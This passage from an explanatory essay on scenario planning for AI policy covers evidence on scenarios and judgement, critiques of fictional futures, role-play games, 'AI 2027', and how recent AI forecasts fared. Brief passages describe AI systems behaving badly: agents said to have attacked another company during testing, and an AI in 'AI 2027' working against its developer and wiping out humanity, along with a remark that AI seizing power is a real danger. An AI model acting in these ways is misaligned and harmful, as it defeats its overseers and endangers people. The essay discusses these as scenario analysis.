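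Shell used scenarios and coped well with a shock, but it might have coped well without them, so the story doesn't show that the scenarios were the reason. People also retell the story because it ended happily. Suppose scenarios were useless, and each of those 380 or so companies had a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of looking far-sighted in the next crisis. About 19 of them would have a success story, and few people would write about the rest.

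Comparing many companies doesn't show whether scenario planning improves results. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that firms using scenarios tended to grow faster and earn higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong firms may simply be more likely to plan this way.

### Experiments on judgement

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing how scenarios change people's judgement. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, studied overconfidence. If someone gives ten ranges and is 90 per cent sure of each, about nine should contain the true value, but most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins and market share. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. The experiment had no control group, so some of the change may have come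 from thinking about the question twice.

When Schoemaker asked people to invent reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes shrank because they didn't believe the reasons, as he explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*. An unconvincing story about extinction could therefore leave officials more certain that nothing much will happen. Contrary to Schoemaker's main result, Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that students who used scenarios were more confident in their 50-year forecasts than a control group was.

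Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced people on real decisions in three workshops at US transport agencies, where executives and government planners judged investments such as highways, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. In the first two workshops, each expert answered a questionnaire, worked through one assigned scenario with a group and answered the questionnaire again. The groups then compared their scenarios, and everyone answered it a third time.

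In the second workshop, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. The scenarios mainly affected which investments they favoured. Of the changes experts made after working with a single scenario, 47 per cent were favourable to the investment, compared with 63 per cent for investments that were useful in that scenario. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert's advice about an investment such as a port depended partly on which scenario the expert received. Officials who show a minister only one scenario may therefore influence which investments the minister chooses.

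The third workshop is the most encouraging for planners who want to act in stages. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from specific projects to a general allocation of money. They chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before seeing the scenarios and 50 per cent of the time afterwards. But none of the workshops had a control group, the experts weren't accountable for their advice, and the study didn't test whether the flexible choices led to better outcomes.

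Extreme scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) showed 68 business students 20 weeks of past demand for six products and asked them to forecast the next week. Students who saw only the figures missed the true average demand of 125 units by about 17. Those who also read a best-case and a worst-case story missed by 23 or 24. They seem to have relied on whichever story matched the latest figure and discounted the other.

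The test put scenarios at a disadvantage. The researchers had generated demand at random around a fixed level, so no scenario could have improved the forecast. But officials could make the same mistake with AI if they believed the extinction scenario after an accident and the utopian one after a medical breakthrough.

Training in probability has better support. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

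Mellers and colleagues scored accuracy from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Among people working alone, forecasts made in the middle of the period a question was open scored 0.40 with either no training or scenario training, and 0.36 with probability training. Over the whole first year and across all groups, scenario training did better than no training, and probability training did better than both. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in a four-year series of tournaments.

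The questions Mellers and colleagues asked stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the benefit of the training may not carry over to forecasts for 2075. But the training is cheap, and officials could take it before they estimate odds.

### Probabilities that total more than 100 per cent

Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for many years, found that people who dwell on scenarios can give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts forecast best in his study, but they were prone to this mistake, according to CXO Advisory's summary of his book. Each scenario makes its outcome easier to imagine, and people raise that outcome's probability without lowering the others.

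Suppose an official reads one scenario for each class of outcome and assigns these invented probabilities: 15 per cent to extinction, 25 to lock-in, 40 to limited change, 45 to a good but flawed future and 15 to a near-best future. The total is 140 per cent. Dividing each number by 1.4 brings the total to 100 and lowers extinction to 10.7 per cent.

Corrections like this can help. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, researchers made analysts' probabilities consistent and then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61 per cent. But dividing everything by the same number assumes that the stories inflated every estimate by the same proportion. If only the extinction story was vivid, the corrected figure for extinction will still be too high, so the official should also compare it with an estimate made before reading any scenarios.

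### The case against fictional futures

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the US think tank the Brookings Institution, criticises the growing use of fictional scenarios in security policy. It describes a shift from asking how likely an event is to asking how bad it would be. This can help when nobody knows the odds, but people still form impressions of how likely events are. They may fix on one scenario, find a story more believable because it has more detail, or become so frightened by a scenario that they ignore its probability.

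Their examples suggest that these mistakes can be dangerous. In 1960, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for one encouraged the government to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

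The best defence of fictional scenarios is that people who avoid them still rely on assumptions about the future, usually that it will resemble the past. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies didn't act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they found the plot highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson accept this point and think it is better to examine fictional futures deliberately than to be influenced by familiar ones without noticing.

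They also describe a successful exercise, Dark Winter, a 2001 simulation of a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal governments would clash. Those weaknesses would matter in many epidemics, so the exercise was useful even if no one ever attacked with smallpox.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend scenarios that change as little about the world as possible and rely on abilities that people and machines already have. This rule would exclude silly stories, but also some surprising events that could really happen. In 2020, a story in which AI agents attacked another company during testing would probably have broken the rule, yet OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face six years later. It may be better to allow a large departure from the present as long as the writers identify it and ask forecasters how likely it is.

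These critics still see a danger from AI. They call the famous story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips extraordinarily implausible, but they consider an AI that deliberately seizes power a more likely danger.

### What role-playing can show

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Its facilitators have described patterns from 43 games over four years. Races between developers made the situation less stable, and players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. They often reached agreements, but these could be fragile. Poor cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

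These reports are a good source of ideas. For example, an official drafting a treaty might realise that it doesn't cover stolen AI models. But the organisers decide how fast AI improves in the game and how racing affects safety, so the results partly reflect their assumptions. Players also risk nothing, so they may take chances that a president wouldn't.

The evidence also comes from people who run the exercise. A stronger test would be to question players before and after a game and compare them with similar people who spent the same time reading a briefing.

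### "AI 2027" as a test case

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, and drew on existing trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had correctly anticipated several developments, including the importance of chatbots.

In "AI 2027", the leading American company automates its own research and then finds evidence that its newest AI is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on because it fears losing to China, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to AI that is easier to monitor and builds a superintelligence it can control. This ending was added later to show a more hopeful possibility, but it still leaves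 a small committee with enormous power, which could lead to a dystopian lock-in.

Both endings follow from the same rapid progress, so officials who used only this story couldn't test a plan against limited change.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, graded the story's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and later put the figure nearer 75 per cent. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would arrive after about 49 months, in spring 2029, and at 75 per cent, in late 2028.

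This calculation is only a rough guide, because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that effect could be stronger or weaker than its authors assumed. They also graded their own predictions, though they deserve credit for making them specific enough to grade and for reporting a shortfall. Results from 2025 can't show which ending is more likely, because the two endings don't split until later.

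A story like this can be useful even if it has almost no chance of coming true in full. Suppose it has 20 independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is about 0.08 per cent. But the case for a reporting law might depend on only two of them: that companies use their best AI internally before releasing it, and that the government doesn't know what that AI can do. The chance that both are right is 49 per cent. Officials should therefore pick out the details that matter to their decision and estimate how likely those are.

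Readers can easily mistake the story for a forecast because it has a year in its title. When it came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Suppose, using invented odds again, that the chance of arrival is 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in each of the next few years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that it has arrived doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. A critic who declares the story refuted on 1 January 2028 would be wrongly treating 2027 as a deadline.

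### How recent AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters have a short but useful record on AI progress. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. The table gives some of the results, with RE-Bench scores measured against a human expert baseline of 1.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
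| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

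The forecasters did well on most of the tests, but they expected much slower progress in cybersecurity than occurred and only about half the actual revenue. Part of the revenue error may have come from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they weren't sceptics. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and how much the public would worry about technology.

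They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. A single result doesn't prove them wrong, because events with a 30 per cent chance should happen three times in ten.

Some more recent forecasts also look too low. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. By early May, before the survey closed, a new measurement had put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so nearly all the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

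Forecasters have also expected AI to advance faster than it did. Montgomery and Nelson cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's early prediction of a 90 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. He later called the prediction "complete gibberish".

The recent results are a reason to give somewhat more weight to fast progress and to check triggers more often. They are much weaker evidence about extinction or utopia, which also depend on whether people can control AI and what they do with it. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass them at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group was right about timing, let alone which outcome to expect.

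Long-range forecasts also take a long time to check. In 1988 and 1997, experts forecast changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, and researchers could not fully score those forecasts until 2022. Forecasters can at least study past cases of those events, but there are none of extinction from AI, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for distrusting estimates of it.

### A short checklist

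People outside the planning team can check for most of the common mistakes by reading the finished plan.

- No scenario would change the decision. If officials would require a licence in every scenario, either the licence is a good idea throughout or the scenarios differ in ways that don't matter. They should look for a plausible future in which another plan would be better.
- The plan doesn't state its values. It might recommend a national AI project without saying how bad lock-in would be compared with extinction. The officials should publish the score they gave each outcome so that people with different values can redo the calculation.
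- The probabilities for exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100 per cent. The officials should reconsider them together.
- No trigger has an owner and a date. "We will monitor progress" gives nobody a job to do. The plan should name the office that takes the measurement, the date of the next check, the level that requires action and the person who must act.
- Every scenario supports the plan that officials already preferred. They should ask an informed opponent to write the future in which it fails worst, and publish that scenario with the others even if they keep the plan.
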